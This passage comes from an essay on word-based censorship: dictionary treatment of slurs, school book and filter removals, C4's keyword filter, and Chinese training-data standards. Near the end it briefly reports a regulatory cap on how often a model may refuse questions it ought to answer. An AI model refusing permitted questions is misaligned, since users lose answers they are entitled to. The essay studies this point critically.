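People object to obscenities mainly because the words are coarse. A slur insults a particular group, and a member of that group may open a dictionary and find the insult listed as a name for them. So someone can approve of Burchfield's decision and still think an editor should leave slurs out.

David Guralnik left sexual obscenities and ethnic slurs out of the second edition of *Webster's New World Dictionary of the American Language* in 1970, though he included slang and thousands of Americanisms, according to *New American Dictionary*, a newspaper report from that year. In his foreword, he explained that the sexual obscenities needed little explanation and might keep the book away from some students. He called ethnic slurs the "true obscenities" and thought the dictionary could do without them because people encountered them less and less often.

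His reason for omitting the obscenities was at least practical, given how schools have treated dictionaries. The claim that slurs were dying out is much weaker. Even if it was true in 1970, people who read older books or heard the words from older relatives would still need to know what they meant.

The case for omission is stronger in a thesaurus, because people consult one to find a word to use. Decades before Guralnik's edition, the publisher Thomas Y. Crowell removed "all uncomplimentary racial allusions" from its version of Roget's thesaurus, Time reported. Earlier printings had grouped "Jew" with words such as "usurer", "extortioner" and "impostor", which came close to recommending the insult.

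#### The lawsuit over "Jew"

Marcus Shloimovitz, a Manchester businessman, sought a court injunction to stop the publisher, the Clarendon Press, from using the Oxford definitions of "Jew". These included "a grasping or extortionate usurer" for the noun and "to cheat" for the verb, according to the news agency JTA.

In *To jew or not to jew*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Burchfield (1982) wrote that the lawsuit began in 1971 and that the court found for Oxford. By his account, the court agreed that a large dictionary records how people use the language now and how writers used it in the past. He was on the winning side and was writing about a decade later. He called the verb's use "regrettable" but argued that offensive words "can't be swept under the carpet", and said that his larger dictionaries still defined the verb in the same way.

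Other publishers made varying concessions. While the case was pending, the *Twentieth Century* dictionary put "offensively" before the hostile senses and dropped the word "cheat", which Shloimovitz accepted as a reasonable compromise, JTA reported. Collins later removed the sense of a miser or cheat altogether, saying the usage was no longer appropriate and denying that Shloimovitz's ten-year campaign had influenced the decision, according to JTA. By 1989 the *Concise Oxford* labelled its entry as derogatory and racially offensive, and its editors promised a further note calling the stereotype "deeply offensive". Jewish campaigners welcomed the note but told Deseret News that it was not enough.

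The label was the best of these solutions for a general dictionary. A reader could mistake an unlabelled hostile sense for an ordinary one. If the dictionary left the sense out, a reader who met the verb in a Victorian novel might not realise the author was repeating a slander.

#### The campaign against Merriam-Webster

The n-word caused a similar dispute in the United States. *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary* defined it as "a black person" and added that it was usually offensive. In 1997 Delphine Abraham, a Black computer technician from Ypsilanti, Michigan, complained to the publisher and started a petition by e-mail. Kweisi Mfume, president of the civil rights organisation NAACP, took up her cause that October. He objected that the dictionary gave this meaning instead of first identifying the word as a slur, according to the African American Registry.

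The publisher answered that the slur was abhorrent but still part of the language, and that leaving it out would create the "false impression that racial slurs are no longer a part of our culture". This argument is also a good reply to Guralnik. The quotation appears in the Washington Examiner's *Improper Nouns* (1998), a column that is hostile to the NAACP and ridicules Abraham and Mfume for insisting that the word was not a noun.

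They were wrong about the grammar but had a reasonable complaint about the definition. The editors had defined the word as "a black person" and left the contempt, which is also part of its meaning, to a label at the end. A definition such as "an insulting name for a black person" would have covered both. Oxford's editors had already used that form in 1989, when they defined "yid" as a usually offensive "name for a Jew".

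JTA reported that Merriam-Webster set up a panel and agreed to mark about 200 words as offensive, but refused to remove them from its 1999 edition. In 2003 a chain e-mail announced that the NAACP had won and that the dictionary would finally identify racial slurs as slurs. Joanne Despres of Merriam-Webster corrected the e-mail in *NAACP WINS* (2003). She wrote that since 1993 the *Collegiate* had included a paragraph on how offensive the n-word was, and that the only real change was moving the label from the end of the definition to the beginning.

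The change was small but useful, because a reader who looks only at the first few words now sees the warning. *Dictionary Boycotts and the Power of Popular (Re)Definition* (2021) finds that boycotts often led to similarly limited changes, and argues that lexicographers should treat such protests as a reason to rethink how they work.

Omitting slurs makes the most sense in a small dictionary or one for children, whose editors have to leave out most of the language anyway. Burchfield himself defended the inclusion of offensive words only in large dictionaries. In other dictionaries a label is more useful, especially to people learning English as a foreign language, who may not know from experience how much a word will hurt. Editors can also use a label to show whose use of a word is offensive. The OED's 2019 entry for "yid", quoted in Language Log's *Yid*, describes the word as offensive "in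 non-Jewish usage". The entry also records its use for supporters of Tottenham Hotspur, a London football club, often by the supporters themselves. In 2020 the club objected to that addition.

These decisions now affect people who have never chosen a dictionary. In a study of ethnic slurs in Oxford's online dictionary, Pettini notes that Oxford licenses its content to Google, Microsoft and Apple. Search engines and new computers can therefore reproduce the dictionary's omissions and badly placed labels.

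### Dictionaries withdrawn from schools

Some school officials have removed whole dictionaries because of a few entries. Some California schools banned the *Dictionary of American Slang* in 1963, according to WordDisk's page of the same name. Schools in Anchorage, Alaska, removed the *American Heritage Dictionary* in 1976 over objectionable language, according to lists of banned books, which give little detail.

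The removal in Menifee, California, lasted only days. In January 2010 a parent complained that a child had looked up "oral sex" in *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate*. *Sexy Words Prompt Calif. District to Remove Class Dictionaries* (Aarons, 2010) reported that the 9,000-pupil district then took the dictionary out of all its schools. On 26 January a committee of parents, teachers and administrators returned it to the fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms at the school where the complaint began. Parents could ask for a different dictionary, and none came to the meeting to object, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banned dictionary to return to Riverside County school*.

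The disputed entry, "oral sex", may not have been in the dictionary. The National Coalition Against Censorship (NCAC, 2010) found that the edition in question, the tenth, did not contain the term. A University of Illinois blog quotes a Merriam-Webster definition of it, perhaps from another edition. Either way, the pupils lost access to the whole dictionary while the committee decided.

The removal of dictionaries from school libraries in Escambia County, Florida, began with a rule rather than a complaint about a dictionary. A state law of May 2023, HB 1069, let residents object to school library books that depict or describe "sexual conduct". The next month the county school board told its librarians to review every book and take out any that might break the law. By December they had set aside more than 1,600 titles, including five dictionaries and eight encyclopedias, as The 19th (2024)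 reported. The librarians had reason to include dictionaries, because a definition of a sexual act does describe sexual conduct. Popular Information's *Florida school district removes dictionaries from libraries, citing law championed by DeSantis* attributes the removals to the law's broad wording.

The district denied banning the dictionaries and said it had only pulled books for review. Snopes (2024), a fact-checking site, agreed that "banned" was inaccurate but confirmed that the dictionaries had been off the shelves. The dictionaries were not on a list of books under review dated 11 January 2024, one day after Popular Information's report, so they may have passed. Fewer than 100 titles had completed the process by then, so most others faced a long wait.

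The legal disputes have outlasted the removal of the dictionaries. The district was soon sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and a federal judge let the case proceed, according to the Free Speech Project's *Florida school district sued after dictionary and other books removed from schools*. Jensen (2025) reports in *The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now* that another federal judge ruled in August 2025 for publishers who had challenged HB 1069 itself, and that Florida appealed. In October 2026 a divided federal appeals court ruled that Florida school board members must testify about why they removed particular library books but can still refuse to explain why they adopted a general removal policy, according to Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says*.

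## What happens when libraries remove or block by keyword?

When a library removes or blocks material by keyword, it takes out whole books or web pages. The harmless ones it takes out are often about the subject it was trying to restrict. Filters meant to stop pornography have blocked pages about condoms far more often than pages about health in general. A search of a naval library for books promoting diversity caught histories of racism. In some recent removals that look like keyword searches, officials chose the items in other ways.

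### Internet filters and the law behind them

Companies began selling internet filters in the 1990s, and the early products mostly blocked pages by matching words. *Internet Filters* (Heins, Cho and Feldman, 2006) reviews dozens of tests of these products. One filter blocked the Archie R. Dykes Medical Library at the University of Kansas because of the name "Dykes". Another, CYBERsitter, blocked an Amnesty International news item about "at least 21" people killed or wounded in Indonesia. Its list contained the phrase "least 21", presumably to catch age warnings on pornographic sites.

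CYBERsitter could also delete a single word and display the rest of the page. It cut "homosexual" from a statement that the Catholic Church opposes homosexual marriage, so readers saw a statement that the Church opposes marriage. Blocking the whole page would have done less harm, because readers would have known that something was missing.

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in 2000, applies to schools and libraries that accept federal discounts on internet access. According to the Federal Communications Commission's guide, *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, these schools and libraries must block pictures that are obscene or are child pornography and, on computers that minors use, pictures that are "harmful to minors". Staff may turn the filter off for an adult with a lawful purpose.

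The law therefore covers only some pictures. But obscenity is a legal judgement that depends partly on local standards, and no filter can make it. Heins and colleagues point out that even the narrowest settings on commercial filters blocked text as well as pictures, including much that no court would have found obscene.

The American Library Association and others sued in 2001, and three federal judges struck down the part of the law that applied to libraries. They found that filter companies gathered suspect pages by keyword search and sorted them largely by machine. The companies had staffs of eight to a few dozen people, and 10,000 to 30,000 new pages arrived each day. Even at 10,000 pages a day, three dozen reviewers would have had nearly 280 pages each.

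The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2003. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four of the nine justices, compared filtering to a librarian's choice of which books to buy. Justice David Souter, who dissented, compared it to "buying an encyclopedia and then cutting out pages". Souter's comparison seems closer, because a library with an internet connection already has the page and pays a company to withhold it, usually without a librarian looking at it first.

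Several justices upheld the law because adults could ask for an unfiltered connection, but many adults did not know they could. In a survey by the Rhode Island branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), more than a third of library directors said they did not tell patrons that the library had a filter or that they could have it disabled.

### What the filters blocked in 2002

The most careful measurement from this period is *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, a study by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2002. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health philanthropy, paid for it. To imitate the way teenagers search, the researchers entered 24 health terms and six pornography terms into six search engines popular with teenagers. The health topics ranged from diabetes and breast cancer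 to pregnancy prevention and abortion.

Two raters sorted the 3,987 resulting sites into 2,467 with health information, 516 with pornography and 1,004 with neither. The researchers added 586 health sites that online directories recommended for teenagers. They tested six filters common in schools and libraries, and one made for homes, at two or three settings each. The least restrictive setting was meant to block only pornography. The intermediate one added subjects such as nudity, weapons and illegal drugs, and the most restrictive covered everything a school or library might plausibly want to block.

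| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked | Non-pornographic results blocked for searches such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% | About 10% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% | 20–27% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% | 50–60% |

Stricter settings caught very little extra pornography. If these averages are applied to the sites from the searches, moving from the least to the most restrictive setting would block about 21 more pornographic sites and about 560 more health sites. Counting only those two kinds of site, precision falls from about 93% to 44%, while recall rises by four percentage points. (This is slightly unfair to the strictest setting, since a school that chose it may have wanted to block sex education too.)

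The last column shows that even at the least restrictive setting, filters were about seven times as likely to block harmless results on condoms, safe sex and gay topics as they were to block health sites in general. The Associated Press' *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites* reported that filters blocked more of the results for "condoms" or "safe sex" than for "birth control" or "herpes", though a teenager with the same worry might type any of them.

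Victoria Rideout of the Kaiser Foundation, who co-wrote the study, concluded that "a little filtering is probably OK". The 1.4% loss at the least restrictive setting is small, and teenagers may well have missed more health information because of their own spelling mistakes than because of the filter. Heins and colleagues answer that a small error rate still means thousands of blocked health sites across the whole web, some of which may have had information not available elsewhere.

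Few institutions seem to have used the setting that both sides were arguing about. California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds* reports that only one of 20 school districts and library systems surveyed had chosen it. If this small survey was typical, the 5% and 24% figures describe what most students encountered. Richardson and colleagues found that how a filter was set mattered more than its brand. Resnick wanted schools and libraries to choose their settings through a "public and open process", according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002).

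These products combined word matching with lists of web addresses and some human review, so the study's percentages do not apply directly to a corpus filter that only matches words.

### School filters since then

Schools now mostly buy filters that sort websites into categories, and each district decides which categories to block. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) is based on records from 16 districts in 11 states. The filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month, although many were of only part of a page, such as an advertisement. Games and social media were among the most blocked categories. In the districts that provided category data, pornography and nudity never reached the top ten.

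Some of the lost health information is now blocked deliberately. Securly, a filter used in more than 20,000 schools, has a "sexual content" category that covers sexual health and LGBTQ advocacy sites and explicitly excludes pornography. The company says that having a separate category helps schools allow such sites for suitable age groups, but a district can also use it to block them all. The Rockwood district in Missouri blocked its middle school pupils from the site of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for young LGBTQ people. They could still open the site of Focus on the Family, a Christian group opposed to gay rights.

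The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reports a national survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in which about 70% of both teachers and students said that filters got in the way of schoolwork. Three-quarters of the teachers said that students found ways around the filters. But a technology officer in Manatee County, Florida, told The Markup that the leading filters now categorise the web well and that few teachers complain.

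Supporters of filtering report similar faults. In *Parents' Survey*, Tutor (2025) writes for the conservative Heritage Foundation about the harm online pornography does to children. She finds that filters often miss obscene material and can block too much content about medical treatment, drugs and relationships.

### Mason City asks ChatGPT

In May 2023, Iowa's governor signed a law that barred school libraries from holding books with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Schools had about three months to comply. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in the Mason City district, said it was "simply not feasible to read every book".

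Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) reports that administrators in an Iowa district compiled a list of books often challenged elsewhere, then dropped from the list those challenged for reasons other than sex. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT whether the book contained a description or depiction of a sex act. If it answered yes, they put the book into storage. Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports that they entered about 50 titles and removed 19, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

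The district's question named a book without supplying its text, so the answer depended on what ChatGPT had learned about the book, not on a keyword search. When Popular Science asked whether the 19 titles contained "explicit or sexual scenes", ChatGPT identified only four that did. Popular Science's question was narrower than the district's, which could explain much of the difference. But ChatGPT also gave contradictory answers about *The Kite Runner*, first that it had little or no explicit sexual content and later that it describes a sexual assault.

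Exman had read many of the books herself, and a school librarian found nothing surprising on the final list. Those checks could catch a book that ChatGPT had wrongly flagged. They couldn't correct the initial selection, which was based on complaints from other places, so a novel with the same kind of scene stayed on the shelf if nobody had challenged it.

### The Naval Academy's 381 books

In spring 2025, the office of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, to remove library books that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion. A Navy spokesman told the Associated Press that officials had searched the library's catalogue by keyword and found about 900 books to review (Newsday, 2025). Officials then examined that list and removed 381 books. The library holds roughly 590,000 printed books, according to The Christian Post's *US Naval Academy removes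 nearly 400 library books in DEI purge*, so the search flagged about one in 650.

The search terms included "racism", "race relations" and "gender identity", according to Public Libraries Online, which cites the *New York Times*. These words identify a book's subject but not its point of view. A history that condemns racism is as likely to have "racism" in its catalogue entry as a book that defends it, and probably more likely. The removed books included Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings* and a study of Holocaust memorials, while Hitler's *Mein Kampf* stayed.

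Human reviewers kept more than half of the 900 books, but they saw only the books that the search had flagged, so they could correct its false matches but would not see any book it had missed.

On 9 May the Pentagon issued its own search terms for all military libraries, most of them more specific, such as "critical race theory", "gender transition" and "white privilege". Martinez (2025), in *Navy reverses course on DEI book ban after Pentagon review*, reports that the new search found about 20 books at the academy, only two or three of which were among the original 381. The academy held the 20 or so books for further review and put nearly all of the 381 back on the shelves, about seven weeks after removing them.

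Both searches served the same policy in the same library, but their results had almost nothing in common. At least one of the lists, and perhaps both, must have been a poor guide to what the policy was meant to remove. We know this only because the Navy published the titles and then searched again.

### The *Enola Gay* photographs

In March 2025, the Associated Press obtained a database of more than 26,000 online images that the US armed forces had marked for removal as diversity content. They included pictures of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Its pilot had named it after his mother.

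The news agency concluded that some files seemed to have been marked only because they contained the word "gay", including pictures of people with that surname. This is very likely, since it is hard to think of another reason to mark a photograph of a bomber, but it is an inference from the results because the Pentagon did not publish a list of search words for the images. A spokesman later blamed mistaken removals partly on "AI tools and other software".

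The same kind of mistake had happened before. In 2003, a US government agency offered people in Iran and China a service for getting around their governments' censorship. Heins and colleagues report that the service's pornography filter blocked the website of the Catholic diocese of Gaylord, a town in Michigan, because "gay" was on its list. A programmer can easily prevent this error by making the filter match only whole words, but such a filter would still have caught the *Enola Gay*, where "gay" is a separate word.

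### How many books, and who should decide?

Two organisations publish the best-known counts of library removals in the United States, and they count different things. PEN America, a writers' group that campaigns for free expression, counts bans in state schools. It defines a ban as any action that removes a book from students, or restricts their access to it, because of its content. A title that two districts remove counts twice. PEN recorded 6,870 bans in the 2024–25 school year, down from 10,046 the year before.

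The American Library Association counts both successful and failed attempts to remove books from public, school and university libraries. It recorded 821 attempts in 2024, aimed at 2,452 different titles. Neither total separates attempts that relied on keywords or software from those that followed a complaint or a person's reading of the book.

Both organisations find that books about minorities make up a large share of the titles they record. Of the titles PEN recorded in 2023–24, 36% featured people or characters of colour and 25% featured LGBTQ people or characters. The association found that books about the two groups together made up 47% of the titles challenged in 2023. Showing that challengers single these books out would also require knowing their share of library collections. For LGBTQ books, that share is probably far below 25% in most school libraries.

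Critics object that PEN's total mixes permanent removals with books that a school has set aside for review. The Naval Academy is outside PEN's count, but under the same definition, a book that was off its shelves for seven weeks would count as much as one that never returned. But the slow pace in Escambia County, Florida, suggests that a review can last most of a pupil's time at a school. The counts would be more useful if they recorded how long each book was missing.

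There is also a serious case for letting parents and communities decide what a school library holds. The law obliges children to attend school, the public pays for the books, and a librarian who selects them is choosing for other people's families. Parents can vote out a school board but not a librarian or a filter company. Local control can also mean fewer restrictions. San Francisco banned filters on library computers for adults and teenagers, although this could cost the library up to $225,000 in federal discounts.

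This argument is strongest when a parent decides for their own child, and weaker when one parent's objection removes a book for everyone. Some libraries avoid this by keeping such books in restricted collections. The law also sets limits. When the Camdenton district in Missouri blocked sites that supported LGBTQ people and left sites hostile to them open, the ACLU sued and won.

Local control also works only if people can find out what their schools block. The Markup found that filter companies treat the full contents of their categories as trade secrets, and that ten of the 16 districts gave students no way to appeal. Cameron Samuels, a student in Katy, Texas, discovered that the school filter blocked the Trevor Project, and challenged the blocking of the whole category. Administrators refused to change it, but the elected school board overruled them and unblocked the category for high school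 students. The board later declined to unblock the Trevor Project for elementary schools.

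## How does a word list filter a web crawl?

Somebody may notice when a school filter blocks the wrong page, because it checks pages as pupils request them. But a corpus filter checks hundreds of millions of pages before training starts, and the people who wrote them never find out. C4 is the best example to study because its makers published each rule and other researchers rebuilt the corpus with and without the word list. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text.

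### From a web archive to a corpus

A team at Google built C4 to train a language model named T5. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe the process in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They started with the April 2019 text from Common Crawl, a public archive that yields about 20 terabytes of web text a month. Most of the archive's text is menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. The team applied nine rules to filter it, which the table groups by how much each one removes.

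| Rule | What goes | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A line does not end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | The line | Menus and headings |
| A line has fewer than three words | The line | Fragments |
| A line contains "Javascript" | The line | Warnings to switch Javascript on |
| The same three sentences occur more than once | Every copy but one | Duplicates |
| A page has fewer than five sentences | The page | Pages with little prose |
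| A page contains "lorem ipsum" | The page | Dummy text that designers use as filler |
| A page contains a curly bracket | The page | Program code |
| A language detector is less than 99% sure that a page is in English | The page | Other languages |
| A page contains any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words" | The page | Offensive language |

The "Javascript" rule is also a word filter, but it removes only the lines that contain the word. An article about the language would keep its other lines, whereas an article with one listed obscenity is removed entirely. The team may have reasoned that a Javascript warning doesn't indicate what the rest of a page contains, while one obscenity often means that there are more. The curly-bracket rule, like the word list, removes the whole page, so a programming lesson is lost along with its code samples.

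Raffel and colleagues justified these rules by usefulness, not safety. They grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as content "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks" they planned to test, such as translating sentences and summarising news.

### Where the list came from

Engineers at Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs, wrote the list for their search suggestions and recommendations. In the accompanying note, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, they admit that their choice of words is subjective. They made it by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for a picture library but poor for training data, because a page about a rape trial may be well worth learning from even though no company would suggest the subject to a customer looking for something else.

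The engineers also invited anyone to add words, particularly in other languages, or to use the list to liven up a game of Scrabble. According to Orr, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, the list has more than 400 words and exists in 28 languages, including Klingon.

Will Orr interviewed one of C4's creators in July 2022 to find out why the team had used the word list. Nine engineers were developing T5, and none of them was "the dataset person". They didn't want to impose their own beliefs about what makes good web content, and nobody felt able to lead the writing of a list. Google would not have let them release one anyway. Its lawyers had also ruled out using the company's own copy of the web, so the team had to clean up a public archive that contained pornography and abuse. They had little time and few people, and an existing public list was a quick solution.

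The creator called this "the best bad option" and the filtering "bone-headed". The team had "somewhat expected but not intended" the loss of writing by and about marginalised people. This account is one person's memory from three years later, after other researchers had criticised the corpus in print, but it fits what Shutterstock wrote about the list.

The team was wrong to think that a borrowed list would keep opinions out of the corpus, because it brought in Shutterstock's opinions, which the company had formed for another purpose. Still, a public list has one advantage over a private one, because outsiders can read it and count what it removes.

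### Why long texts rarely get through

The one-word rule is much more likely to remove long texts than short ones. Suppose that each word in a text has the same small probability *p* of being on the list, whatever the other words are. A single word is not on the list with probability 1 − *p*, and none of the *n* words are on the list with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The filter therefore removes the text with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

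A developer can make the filter less strict by requiring two matches before it removes a text. A text with only one match is then kept, and the probability of removal falls to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). The table shows both rules for a *p* of 1 in 10,000.

| Text | Listed words expected | Removed if one match is enough | Removed if the rule requires two |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story, 400 words | 0.04 | 4% | 0.1% |
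| Long report, 5,000 words | 0.5 | 39% | 9% |
| Novel, 80,000 words | 8 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Requiring two matches saves nearly all the news stories and most of the reports, but hardly any novels. To keep more than half of the novels, the developer would have to allow eight listed words, which would also let through a 400-word page with eight obscenities. A limit on the proportion of listed words works better, because eight words are 2% of the short page and only 0.01% of the novel. The German model for mobile phones described earlier uses a limit of this kind. However, a long document can contain several thoroughly obscene pages and stay under the limit.

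Listed words also cluster in real texts. Someone who swears once tends to swear again, and many long texts contain no swearing. Suppose listed words still make up 1 in 10,000 words but always come in groups of five. A group then appears only once in 50,000 words, and the one-word rule removes about 10% of the reports and 80% of the novels. Clustering therefore spares many texts, but in this example the two-match rule spares no additional ones, because any text with one listed word has at least five.

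Real text lies between these extremes. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) found that the longest document in C4 has 101,898 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so at least one text as long as a novel passed the filter.

C4's rule wastes the most text when a whole reference work counts as one document. Elazar and colleagues found an encyclopedia of the social sciences stored that way in two other training corpora, The Pile and RedPajama. It has 28 million tokens, about as many as 67,000 average pages of C4, and the rule would remove all of it for a single use of the word "sex".

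### How much the list removed from C4

Orr reports that Google's lawyers let the team publish the scripts that build C4 but not the corpus itself. Running the scripts costs thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues ran them for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and posted three versions for anyone to download. The last row and last column of this table follow from their counts.

| Version | Pages | Tokens | Average tokens per page |
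|---|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | About 1,300 |
| After every rule except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | About 500 |
| After every rule | 365 million | 156 billion | About 430 |
| Removed by the word list alone | 30 million | 42 billion | About 1,400 |

The list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed. A developer who reported only the number of pages removed would greatly understate the loss. Elazar and colleagues later counted the fully filtered version with a different method of splitting text into tokens and found 364.9 million documents and 153.6 billion tokens, close enough to confirm the figures for that version.

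Length alone could explain a gap of this size. If a web had nine pages of 300 words for every page of 3,000, and listed words were rare and equally frequent in both, each long page would be about ten times as likely as a short one to contain a listed word. The filter would then remove ten long pages for every nine short ones. The removed pages would average about 1,700 words, compared with 570 for all pages. The gap in C4 may also have other causes. Erotic stories, for example, are long, and the totals don't show how many were removed.

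The list removed far fewer pages than the other rules, which together removed about 700 million. Many of those pages presumably contained listed words too. The 30 million in the table includes only pages that passed every other rule, so these were reasonably clean English prose that the team would otherwise have kept. Most were not mainly sexual.

### When the letters match by accident

A program that searches for strings of letters will find some of them inside harmless words. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. It caused a filter to block the diocese of Gaylord. A filter that matches only whole words avoids the problem but misses plurals, misspellings and words with a symbol in place of a letter, unless the list includes them.

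Whole-word matching also fails when a listed word has an innocent meaning, as in *Enola Gay*. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the Shutterstock list over web pages from August 2024, and the five most common matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". They looked only at text that mentioned a named person, so many of the matches for "dick" probably referred to men called Dick. Orr's article illustrates birds, plants and small animals whose names would get a page removed from C4.

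Filters also miss words on their lists. Orr cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found "swastika" more than 72,000 times in C4, although the Shutterstock list includes it. The one-word rule should have left none. Perhaps someone added the word after Google built the corpus, or the newspaper searched a different copy. A published rule doesn't prove what a corpus contains, so a developer should check the output.

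Some programs replace the matching letters instead of deleting the page. *Obscenity Filters*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, recounts how Yahoo did this in 2001 to stop malicious code in emails. Yahoo's filter changed "eval", a JavaScript command, to "review" wherever the letters occurred, so "medieval" became "medireview" and "evaluation" became "reviewuation". A similar rule turned "expressionist" into "statementist". Yahoo introduced the filter without telling its users. The Warsaw printer who changed "Greek" to "the *akum* language" in 1864 produced the same kind of nonsense. In training data, a bad replacement is arguably worse than a deletion, because the model learns a false word from a text that looks complete.

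A developer can filter by web address instead of by the words on the page. One method is to block known sites, as RefinedWeb did with a partly automated list. This takes little computation, does not remove medical pages for their vocabulary, and catches pornographic sites that consist mostly of pictures. But a mistaken entry removes a whole site, and the list misses objectionable pages on otherwise respectable sites.

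The other method is to look for words inside the address, as the FLUX pipeline does. Addresses have no spaces, so the Scunthorpe problem returns. A filter that looks for "sex" anywhere in an address will catch many pornographic sites, but also local newspapers and councils in Essex and Sussex.

### Who uses word lists now?

Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports is the broadest evidence, and it mostly shows how little developers disclose. They took models from six public rankings and searched each report for terms such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias". Their summary table, which gives only the latest version of most model families, lists three entries under word lists and similar rules: T5 with C4, the Falcon models, and Google's Gemma. It lists four entries, including Gemma, under classifiers that detect toxic text, and another ten, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3,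 under "not mentioned".

Those ten developers may use word lists, classifiers, both or neither. Even the entry for Gemma is uncertain, because its report mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and a heuristic may not be a word list. The survey dates from early 2025, so it doesn't cover models released since.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists on web text at all, but the open projects from 2025 and 2026 described earlier still use them, usually in a milder form than C4's. A developer can also inherit a word list by training on text that others have filtered. C4 supplied 12.5% of the training text for LaMDA, a later Google model, according to Orr. That text had already been filtered with the Shutterstock list.

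A developer can also inherit a word list without choosing one. According to Orr, C4 supplied 12.5% of the training text for LaMDA, a later Google model. That text had already been filtered with the Shutterstock list.

### China's keyword libraries

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), details what regulators expect of word lists. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public must filter all "illegal and unhealthy" information out of their training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual sampling. They must also keep a keyword library that covers 17 kinds of risk. Eight concern politics and public order, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting obscenity, and nine are forms of discrimination.

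The document recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. It also calls for weekly updates. The library "shall" be comprehensive, but its size "should" be at least 10,000, and according to a note, "should" marks a recommended provision. Missing a recommended figure does not affect a company's overall result. The minimums for the separate risks add up to only 2,500, so a company that aims for 10,000 has to decide where the other 7,500 keywords belong.

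The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) then set out a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies must still filter all training data before using it, but the methods "include but are not limited to" keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The figure of 10,000 now appears in an appendix marked "for reference". Based on this text alone, a company could probably filter its training data with classifiers and no keywords.

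A companion standard that took effect on the same day, GB/T 45652-2025, closes that gap. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a company that trains on text fails the assessment if it lacks a keyword library, a library of ambiguous terms or a text classifier. The standard sets no minimum size for the libraries. A company must also build separate tools, such as keyword libraries and classifiers, for each language it uses, but adapting the filter to each language's grammar and context is optional.

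The library of ambiguous terms is a sensible requirement, especially for Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. A forbidden string can appear by accident where one word ends and the next begins. English would have the same problem without spaces, because "therapist" and "the rapist" would look the same.

The three documents limit what may remain in the data, but none requires a company to delete every page that contains a keyword. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% of them free of the risks. A check of at least 10% of the data, by keywords, classifiers or similar means, must find 98% acceptable. If an assessor counted every keyword match as a failure, the second limit would be very hard to meet without C4's rule. The Shutterstock list of some 400 words matched about 8% of the pages that C4's other rules had let through, and a library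 25 times as long could match many more. A cautious company might therefore delete every page with a match.

The standards do require companies to discard a whole source, including its acceptable content, if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is illegal or unhealthy. A source can be a website, a supplier or an entire public dataset, whereas C4's filter removes single pages.

These rules are much closer to censorship in Perrin's sense than C4's filter was, because the state decides what must be removed, starting with political speech. But the companies choose the actual keywords, so two of them may remove quite different texts under the same standard. Regulators may also be unable to enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely, according to an editorial note to the English translation of GB/T 45654-2025.

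The 2024 document allows a finished model to refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it ought to answer, including questions about China's political system, ethnicity and health. It sets no similar limit on how much text a company may remove from training data. Both data checks cover only the text that remains, so a company could delete every medical page in its corpus and still pass them.

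## What happens to quoted, scholarly and medical text?

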